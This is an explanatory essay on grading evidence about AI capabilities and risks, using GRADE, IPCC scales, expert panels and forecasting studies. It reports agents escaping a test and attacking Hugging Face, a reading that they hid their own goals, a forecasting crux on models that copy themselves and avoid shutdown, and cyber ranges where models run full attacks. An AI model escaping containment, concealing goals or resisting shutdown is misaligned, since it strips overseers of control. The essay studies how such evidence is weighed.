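A likely explanation is that faster coding moves the bottleneck to later stages such as review. This fits the study by He and colleagues, in which the load on reviewers doubled. But the data on review and on releases come from different programmers. Testing the explanation would require following the same teams from the first line of code to the released product.

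### Why counting studies misleads

Simply counting the studies for and against is an unreliable shortcut, because the count can easily change with the choice of studies. A summary of earlier research by He and colleagues cites three experiments in which AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, a field study that found about 40% more pull requests in engineers' heaviest weeks of AI use, METR's finding of a slowdown, and a public-sector study that found no significant change. An enthusiast who includes all six counts four in favour, one against and one neutral. A sceptic who leaves out the three experiments, on the grounds that isolated tasks are unlike real work, counts one of each.

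A count also ignores how large each effect is and how precisely it was measured. Suppose a tool helps, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Of ten such studies, about three will report a benefit and seven will report "no significant effect". The chance that a majority finds the benefit is about 5%. With thirty studies it falls below 1%, so adding studies makes the count more likely to be wrong. If all ten studies measured the same outcome, pooling their results would detect the benefit more than 99% of the time.

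In such a count, METR's follow-up would appear as two findings of no effect, although METR interprets the same data as weak evidence of a speedup.

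## Grading how strong the evidence is

Two reviews can both conclude that AI help makes no difference to beginners, one based on ten large trials and the other on a single small one. Evidence grading is a way to judge which conclusion deserves more trust by following stated rules. The most common rules are those of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization.

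### How GRADE works

Reviewers grade each outcome separately, because the same studies can be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. Among low-risk passengers, the stockings cut symptomless clots in deep veins from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the certainty of this evidence is high. The certainty is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the confidence interval includes a small increase. The certainty is low for swollen legs, because the trials used an unvalidated scale and did not blind the measurement.

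The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Randomised trials start at high. Studies that did not assign the treatment at random start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. (Reviewers who use a newer tool for assessing bias can start both at high, but they should then usually take two levels off the non-randomised studies for the same reason.)

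Reviewers next consider five reasons to lower the level. A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two:

- Risk of bias. The studies have flaws that could tilt the result. METR's second trial with programmers would lose at least one level here, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.
- Inconsistency. The results differ widely and nobody can explain why. If there is a convincing explanation, such as beginners gaining where experts lose, reviewers can grade the two groups separately.
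- Indirectness. The people, tool, comparison or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question. With AI, the tool is often an older model.
- Imprecision. There were so few participants or events that the confidence interval includes answers that would lead to different decisions.
- Publication bias. Unfavourable studies may be missing, which is one form of reporting bias. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, recommends suspicion when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry.

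To judge imprecision, reviewers have to decide how large an effect must be to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steroids for pneumonia, which prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If preventing 5 deaths is enough to matter, the whole interval lies above the threshold and the evidence keeps its level. If the threshold is 10, the interval crosses it and the evidence loses a level. Evidence usually loses two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

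Reviewers can also lower the evidence rating by one level when a small study reports a large effect, even if the confidence interval crosses no threshold. Large effects are rare in randomised trials, and attempts to replicate them often fail. Reviewers therefore check whether the studies had enough participants to detect a modest effect.

The level can be raised for three reasons, mostly when the studies are non-randomised. The first is a large effect, one that at least doubles or halves the risk. The second is that a higher dose produces a larger effect. The third applies if the likely biases would all make the effect look smaller, because the true effect is then probably larger than the studies found.

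The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer meets the first two conditions. Its rating would start at low, because no ethical trial could have made people smoke. But the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 put the risk for average smokers at nine to ten times that of non-smokers, and the risk for heavy smokers at twenty times or more. An effect that large, which also grows with the dose, can raise the rating to high.

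The result is one of four levels, each with its own wording for the conclusion:

| Level | What it means | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "improves" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "likely improves" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may improve" |
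| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "we are very uncertain whether it improves" |

Ideally two people grade the evidence independently and then agree on a level, and they have to write down the reason for every change.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks without human guidance. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

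The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate, that interval corresponds to a range from 5 fewer to 11 more successes per 100 novices with AI.

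Someone might base two claims on this trial. The first is that AI models from mid-2025 made little or no difference to whether such novices completed the sequence. The second is that the leading models of late 2026 make little or no difference either. The grades below are illustrative and do not come from Hong and colleagues. They are based on this trial alone, with the assumption that a change of 3 successes per 100 would matter.

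| | Mid-2025 models | Late-2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change (only one trial) | No change (only one trial) |
| Indirectness | No change | Down at least one |
| Imprecision | Down two | Down two |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| Illustrative grade | Low | Very low |

The trial was well designed. An independent statistician assigned the participants, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without, and the main analysis counted all of them as failures. Hong and colleagues relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. None of this seems serious enough to lower the evidence rating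 by a level.

Publication bias is harder to rule out. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and it had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of no clear effect suits developers. But Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial, and nobody can detect a pattern of missing studies from one study. A stricter grader could take off a level here and rate the first claim very low. Readers who disagreed about the grade could then see that they disagreed about this row.

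Imprecision is the main reason for lowering the certainty rating. Only nine people completed the sequence, and the interval includes both an important gain and an important loss. In GRADE's wording, access to mid-2025 models *may* have made little or no difference. A headline saying that AI does not help novices in the laboratory would greatly overstate the certainty of this result.

The trial gives much stronger evidence against a very large effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of about 22 per 100. If only a gain of at least 20 per 100 mattered, the interval would lie entirely below the threshold, and the evidence that these models gave these novices no such gain would keep its high rating. But a much smaller gain could matter to a biosecurity agency, because a single success might be enough to cause harm.

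Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, even though people with AI had finished it slightly less often. The estimate could be above 1 because the model also uses results from the other tasks, and the AI group did better on four of the five.

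The claim that mid-2025 models help with a typical task would also rate low at best. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, which lowers the rating by at least one level. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results, and participants decided which tasks to attempt. Together, these justify lowering the rating by another level. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is only indirect evidence about who would finish.

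For late-2026 models, the grade falls to very low because the evidence is indirect. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial, and novices may have become better at using them. Many participants also made limited use of the models they had, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

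A very low grade for "today's models make no difference" means that the trial can't rule out danger from current models, but its weaknesses aren't evidence of that danger either. Sceptics and campaigners would both need a new trial, with more people and newer models, to support their case.

### What ten test runs can show

Imprecision is just as much a problem when researchers test a model by itself, because long tests are expensive and evaluators often run each one only a few times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, on which models attempt a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described that model as a step up over earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals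 Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

It would be natural to say that the success rate had doubled. The Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a proportion, shows how little ten runs can establish. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* the number of runs, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

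> interval = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The table gives the same calculation for AISI's two results and for three invented ones.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (invented) | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
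| 30 of 100 (invented) | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 50% to 69% |

The intervals for AISI's two results overlap a lot, but the true success rates could still differ, so it is better to compare the results directly. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

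The newer checkpoint may well be better, and it also completed a second range, which no model had done before. But a rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 is weak evidence of improvement and doesn't justify calling the newer checkpoint "twice as capable". The top row of the table shows that even a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of one in four.

The Wilson interval covers only random variation between runs on the same network, not the difference between that network and a real company's. AISI's cyber ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the evidence would lose at least another level for indirectness if the claim were about attacks on well-defended companies.

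### A review that adapted GRADE to machine learning

Mai, Quy and colleagues (November 2026) applied an adapted form of GRADE to machine-learning research in their preprint *Not Every Input Needs Everything*. It covers 2,289 studies of routing, which means deciding which part of a neural network, which model or which AI agent should handle a request. The studies mostly measure success on benchmarks and differ too much to pool their results.

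Mai and colleagues compared how often researchers claim better quality or lower computing costs for different approaches. They rated the evidence as low for one of their four comparative findings about performance and very low for the other three. They gave their highest rating, moderate, to the evidence for a descriptive finding about which designs researchers use.

The reasons would be familiar to a medical reviewer. Most studies compare a new method with baselines its inventors picked. Mai and colleagues judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Only a quarter of the studies reported repeated runs or another measure of how much their results varied. Of the studies built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the models had already seen the test questions.

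One finding was also inconsistent. The more often researchers claimed that an approach improved quality, the less often they seemed to claim that it lowered computing costs, with a correlation of −0.54. Among studies from named journals and conferences, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The methods may still work, but the low ratings mean that published success rates aren't a reliable way to choose between them. The review covers only one area of AI research, though the same weaknesses are common in others.

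Anyone copying the adaptation has to decide what starting rating to give benchmark comparisons, because the preprint is inconsistent. Its text starts them at low, like observational studies, but a note to its table of ratings starts everything at high. The best-supported comparison has a published rating of low because two serious problems, risk of bias and indirectness, brought it down from high. If it had started at low, the same problems would have brought it down to very low.

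A fixed starting level is a poor fit for benchmarks. An evaluator can run two models on the same questions under the same conditions, which removes much of the bias that randomisation is meant to prevent. Evidence from such a comparison could reasonably start with a rating of high. Comparing scores that two developers published separately is much closer to an observational study.

### Claims that GRADE fits badly

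GRADE rates estimates of how much difference something makes. Many important claims about AI are of other kinds.

Under GRADE, a single demonstration with no comparison resembles a doctor's report on one patient, which would normally rate very low. That rating would be too low for AISI's result on its second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The success rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, but the checkpoint can almost certainly complete the range. A reviewer should check whether the success was real, whether anyone helped the model, and whether the conditions match the claim, and can use the grade only for claims about how often the model succeeds.

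Incidents cause a similar problem. Medicine has also had to act on case reports. In November 1961 the German maker of thalidomide withdrew the drug after a paediatrician linked it to severe birth defects in a small number of children. The defects were otherwise so rare that a cluster of cases was convincing. To establish that an AI incident happened, investigators need logs, witnesses and access, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. GRADE becomes useful again when someone uses incidents to claim that one developer's models cause more harm than another's. That claim would start with a rating of low and probably fall further, because some companies report more openly than others and outsiders rarely know how many people use each model.

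Mechanistic evidence is evidence about how something works inside, such as a pattern in a neural network that appears when a model gives an answer that conflicts with information it has. GRADE has no starting level for it. The nearest precedent may be *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, which applies GRADE to animal studies. Reviewers of those studies must judge whether a result in mice will hold for patients. A reviewer of AI research could similarly treat a finding about a network's internals as indirect evidence about its behaviour.

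Knowing the mechanism behind an older result can also help in judging whether it still applies. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave novices wrong answers on one of the trial's tasks. If newer models no longer make those errors, that is a specific reason to doubt that the trial's result applies to them.

Forecasts have no study design to start from, but people can check them later. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, so AI did not visibly raise the success rate. One wrong forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but her results over many questions are better evidence about her next forecast than a GRADE level could be.

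### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC, the international climate panel, also has to assess forecasts, mechanisms and events that can't be tested in randomised trials. The first of its two scales is confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. IPCC authors choose a level based on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence, and on how much agreement there is across the evidence and among experts. Theory, computer models and expert judgement all count as evidence, and no study design has a fixed starting level.

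The second scale, likelihood, turns probabilities into words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The laboratory trial shows why it helps to rate both likelihood and confidence. The later analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, which falls in the IPCC's "likely" range. But this figure depends on the statistical model used and on only a few successes, so confidence in it should be low. By default the IPCC attaches likelihood terms only to findings in which it has high or very high confidence, which helps keep readers from mistaking a precise probability for strong evidence.

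"Likely" marks moderate certainty in GRADE's wording but means a probability of at least 66% in the IPCC's. Readers misunderstand the terms even when they know the definitions. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. Printing the number next to the word reduces the misunderstanding.

For AI, the IPCC's approach is better suited to a broad assessment that includes forecasts and mechanisms. But it leaves more to the authors' judgement, and a sceptical reader may find it hard to work out why they chose "medium" over "high". GRADE makes the reasons easier to check, and is the better choice when there are trials or careful comparisons to grade.

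### Whether high standards of proof favour inaction

A grade of "low" can easily become an excuse for doing nothing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Unprecedented harms and harms that are hard to measure leave little evidence until they happen, and developers decide which of their findings to release.

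Their main precedent is the tobacco industry's long delaying campaign. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." By then the evidence on lung cancer was already strong, and it would have qualified for a higher level under GRADE. AI is a harder case because nobody can measure a tenfold increase in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The evidence may therefore stay at "very low" for as long as anyone could still prevent the catastrophe.

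GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the decision to act. *Credible knowledge*, a pilot study of a modified version of GRADE, calls this separation a "critical and defining feature". Panels that make recommendations also weigh benefits against harms. According to *Core GRADE 7*, they make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear.

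A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin is bleeding into the brain, doctors should reverse the drug's effect at once, even though the evidence for doing so is low-quality. Without the treatment the patient may die, and the treatment carries little risk by comparison.

A measure that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss would be $1 billion, a $10 million measure is justified at any probability above 1%, while a $500 million measure needs a probability above 50%. When certainty is very low, nobody knows the probability well, but it may still be clear that it exceeds 1%.

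This reply answers the objection in principle, but the grade can still mislead in political debate. An opponent of regulation can quote "very low certainty" without mentioning that the rating covers only the evidence, and many legislators will hear it as "probably false". A panel can make this harder by publishing the grade together with its recommendation and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. It should also grade the evidence that the proposed measure works. Otherwise a government could adopt an expensive safeguard because a risk is serious, with no good reason to think the safeguard reduces it.

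Casper and colleagues also argue that if governments wait for strong evidence, a company that holds the evidence can delay regulation by keeping it to itself. The separation doesn't solve this problem. They propose that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. This part of their case is hard to dispute, because a duty to disclose test results would also help people who suspect the risks are exaggerated but can't prove it without the same data.

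## Reaching a joint finding when experts disagree

Two reviewers who grade the same evidence differently can usually settle the matter by comparing their reasons. Agreement is harder for forty experts writing about whether humans could lose control of AI, especially if some of them have publicly contradicted each other for years. They can reword a sentence until nobody objects, take a vote, let the chair decide, or write down exactly where they differ. Readers need to know which method the experts used, because "experts agree" could describe the result of any of the first three.

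### Two international assessments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a government summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and more than 30 writers work under him. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. The nominators for the 2026 edition include China but not the United States. Senior advisers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also comment, and Bengio and colleagues say the writers incorporate this feedback "where appropriate". Government nominees and company reviewers can object to a sentence but can't block it.

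The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Their job is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI and to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, without prescribing policy. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026 and a shorter thematic brief in September. The first full report is due in 2027.

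| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The British government chose the chair; countries and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members; the UN does not review or approve their findings |
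| Which sources count | Existing research, including work that no journal has reviewed | Existing research, including preprints and company documents |
| How they express confidence | Ordinary words, with scenarios and forecasts from outside bodies | Ordinary words, with a list of questions the panel cannot yet answer |
| How they show dissent | A disclaimer that the text may not represent any individual's views | A disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point |

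The Safety Report has explained more about its sources than the UN panel has. An interim edition in May 2024 listed the qualities its writers look for, such as a clear description of methods and a fair discussion of objections. The 2025 edition put an asterisk next to references that came mainly from AI companies. The writers still choose which studies to include. The UN panel's account of its process describes a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones in three months, but it gives no rules for finding or selecting studies, so an outsider could not repeat the search.

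Readers can't tell from either disclaimer who disagreed about what. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a book against AI hype. Listing both shows that both were asked for advice, but not that they agree on any particular sentence. The 2025 edition notes that some experts think dangers such as loss of control are decades away, while others expect societal-scale harm within a few years. This is more informative than a disclaimer, though readers still can't tell how many experts hold each view, or why.

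The two bodies are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including that the assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. The UN panel's description of an evidence dilemma also partly repeats the Safety Report's.

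### What the UN panel cannot yet conclude

In the last part of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists seven areas in which it cannot draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI makes it easier for people outside governments to use biological or chemical agents, and under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic
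- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle
- what effects the global supply chain has, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, codes and company policies on AI work in practice
- how AI affects people's autonomy and flourishing, and how effects on individuals add up to effects on society

A sceptic and a campaigner could both sign this list, and legislators can use it to check slogans. The panel thinks nobody knows whether AI will destroy jobs overall or create as many as it destroys, so anyone who says science has shown either is overstating the evidence.

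The panel plans more thematic briefs, on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and will consider what governments say at the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI. It can only synthesise existing research, and it doesn't suggest who should run the missing studies. It also doesn't explain how later reports will record disagreement.

### The complaint about smoothing

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus" although its mandate is to document disagreements. They want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, what it counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also criticised the panel over its members' undeclared interests.

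They slightly misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members reject something. The panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so many of them may endorse them all. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Readers can't tell from either statement how many members objected to a given finding.

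The panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It calls the difference "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes" under different institutions. That might be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, the two studies may cover different periods, and something other than AI could have reduced hiring in the United States. Economists disagree about this. The panel picked one explanation for the conflict between the studies and presented the conflict as support for it. It waits another 27 pages to say that research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

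Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of warning that developers largely design their own safety tests, and then relying heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about capabilities. The main figures have mixed origins:

| Figure in the UN report | Where it comes from | Tie to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI's leaderboard | Scale AI sells data to developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 |
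| Top score on FrontierMath rose from 19% to 88% | Epoch AI | OpenAI commissioned the problems and had access to most of the answers |
| Top score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 36% to about 95% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI |
| The length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | Research of the kind METR publishes | METR gets free model access from developers |

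"Developer-adjacent" is therefore a fair description, at least for these four, and "developer-produced" mostly isn't. The contradiction is also weaker than it looks. A developer has a reason to find few dangers when it tests its own model, and a reason to report a high score when it publishes a benchmark result. The panel could consistently distrust the danger tests and use the benchmark scores with care. It should have told readers about the ties where it gives the numbers, which it doesn't do for FrontierMath. An asterisk like the Safety Report's would have helped, though a rule based on who published a source would miss a test that a developer paid for and someone else published.

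The panel partly answers its critics in its documents. It calls the July report, which it had only three months to write, a baseline for wider consultation. Tucker and colleagues had wondered whether governments could filter the text, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. IPS News reported that Bengio pointed out at the launch that the report recognises several possible futures, including one in which AI's abilities plateau. Presenting several futures is an honest way to forecast, but it doesn't show which members expect which future. A commentary from Fudan University praises the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus in a very short time, though a critic would see that speed as a reason to ask what was left out.

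### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, so much of its evidence comes from OpenAI, directly or through investigators OpenAI gave access to.

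In other respects the brief is an improvement. It separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It also offers two readings of the event, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), presents side by side. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Because the two are stated separately, a sceptic can accept the first and dispute the second. It would also help to know how many of the panel's 40 members found the second convincing.

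The brief makes no recommendations, but dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted. The likely source is a quotation in the press release from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Similarly, in the July press release for its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted its co-chair Maria Ressa as saying that the risks "to our species" are too high, and Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the secretariat, as saying that the report's realities were "independently verified". The panel had summarised published studies, not verified them. A joint finding is only what the members agreed to in the text, so a policymaker who wants to cite one should take it from the text rather than from quotations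 in press releases or news coverage.

The brief came out less than two months after the attack became public, as an "advance unedited version" that the panel plans to update. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### When governments approve every line

Scientists write the full reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments must approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates meet for about a week with the lead authors present and must reach consensus. They can ask to reword or delete a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that would contradict the underlying report.

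This gives the summary an authority that neither AI body has. Saudi Arabia and Denmark have both approved each sentence, so neither can easily dismiss it afterwards. But any government can fight a finding it dislikes. In Berlin in April 2014, some governments feared that figures grouping emissions by countries' income would be used against them in climate negotiations, so delegates removed the figures from the summary. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

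Line-by-line approval is also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double 10 to 18 times in six years. Most findings about what AI can do would be out of date by the time the delegates had approved them.

When governments set up the UN panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide its administration and a greater role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. (Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council's account, had negotiated for the developing countries.) The panel ended up with more freedom than the IPCC, but governments have less reason to feel bound by its findings. The panel could adopt the IPCC's practice of inviting governments and outside experts to comment on drafts, then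 publishing the comments with the authors' answers. This would let a government record an objection without giving it a veto.

### Delphi rounds

In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most stubborn person can have too much influence. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this by keeping opinions anonymous. It usually goes like this:

1. The organisers write statements precise enough to rate, and fix the level of agreement that will count as consensus.
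2. Each expert rates every statement privately and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts rate the statements again, and may change their minds or not.
5. After two or three rounds, the organisers publish the final ratings, including those of statements that fell short.

Anonymity helps people abandon a position without losing face. But some may move towards the majority view merely because it is the majority view, so the organisers should publish the first-round and final ratings, along with the reasons people gave for changing theirs.

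Dropouts can also produce a consensus. Suppose the threshold is 75% and 14 of 20 experts (70%) accept a statement. If three of the dissenters get tired of the exercise and leave, 14 of 17 (82%) accept it, and the statement passes although nobody has changed their mind. The choice of threshold is subjective. Diamond and colleagues (2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found a median threshold of 75%, but more than a quarter of the studies did not define consensus.

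Even a well-run Delphi study measures only agreement. Experts who have all read the same flawed papers will agree, and more rounds of questions won't correct their mistakes.

### Recording the minority

A panel that can't agree can say so. Members of America's National Transportation Safety Board may attach a dissenting statement to a crash report they voted against, and judges have written dissents for centuries. For a scientific panel, a useful minority opinion identifies the sentence in dispute, the number of people on each side, the evidence they rely on and what would change their minds. For the UN panel's finding on jobs, it might read (with invented numbers and views):

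> Twenty-nine members conclude that AI has reduced the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States. Eight think that higher interest rates explain most of the fall, and would reconsider if the fall continued after rates came down. Three think the data are too poor to support a conclusion.

This takes three sentences, and a legislator learns much more from it than from "the evidence is mixed", including what to look at next year.

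The usual objection to publishing a panel's disagreements is that lobbyists will quote the minority and ignore the majority. They probably will, and a panel of 40 that gives two dissenters as much space as the other 38 members would be helping them. Publishing the numbers on each side gives some protection, because readers can see that a 38 to 2 split differs from a 25 to 15 split. If the panel hides the disagreement, the dissenters can still go to the press, and the coverage probably won't include the numbers.

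### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, which goes further than a vote, people with opposing views agree on a question, design a study together, write down beforehand what each side expects, and publish the result jointly, often with a neutral colleague to mediate.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree study the question together, and he took part in one about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the go-between, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income for everyone else. They traced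 the disagreement to Kahneman's earlier questions, which were too crude to tell fairly happy people from very happy ones.

They had good data on exactly the question in dispute. Disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI are mostly about events that haven't happened.

### Sceptics and worried experts, 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in AI or related risks, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over several weeks, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views on the long-term risk.

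At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The median sceptic put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. A panel that averaged the two medians would report a risk of about 10%, a figure neither group held.

One of the top cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to a top crux to narrow the gap between the groups by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. An example with invented numbers shows how evidence that both sides accept can narrow their disagreement so little.

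| | Chance that the answer is yes | Risk estimate now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| Worried expert | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |

Both experts are consistent, because each one's current estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the sceptic, that is 0.1 × 0.55% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.1%. If the answer is yes, both raise their estimates, and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 25. If it is no, the gap shrinks to about 16. The ratio between their estimates moves the opposite way. The worried expert's estimate is 200 times the sceptic's now, and would be 47 times after a yes and 320 times after a no. Anyone who says that new evidence has narrowed a disagreement should therefore say whether they measured it in percentage points or as a ratio.

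The study found little sign that the groups disagreed because one had misunderstood the other, or because they expected very different things from AI in the next few years. Most of the disagreement was about the longer term and about basic outlook, such as how much proof an unprecedented claim needs. The groups were closer when asked a broader question about the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%.

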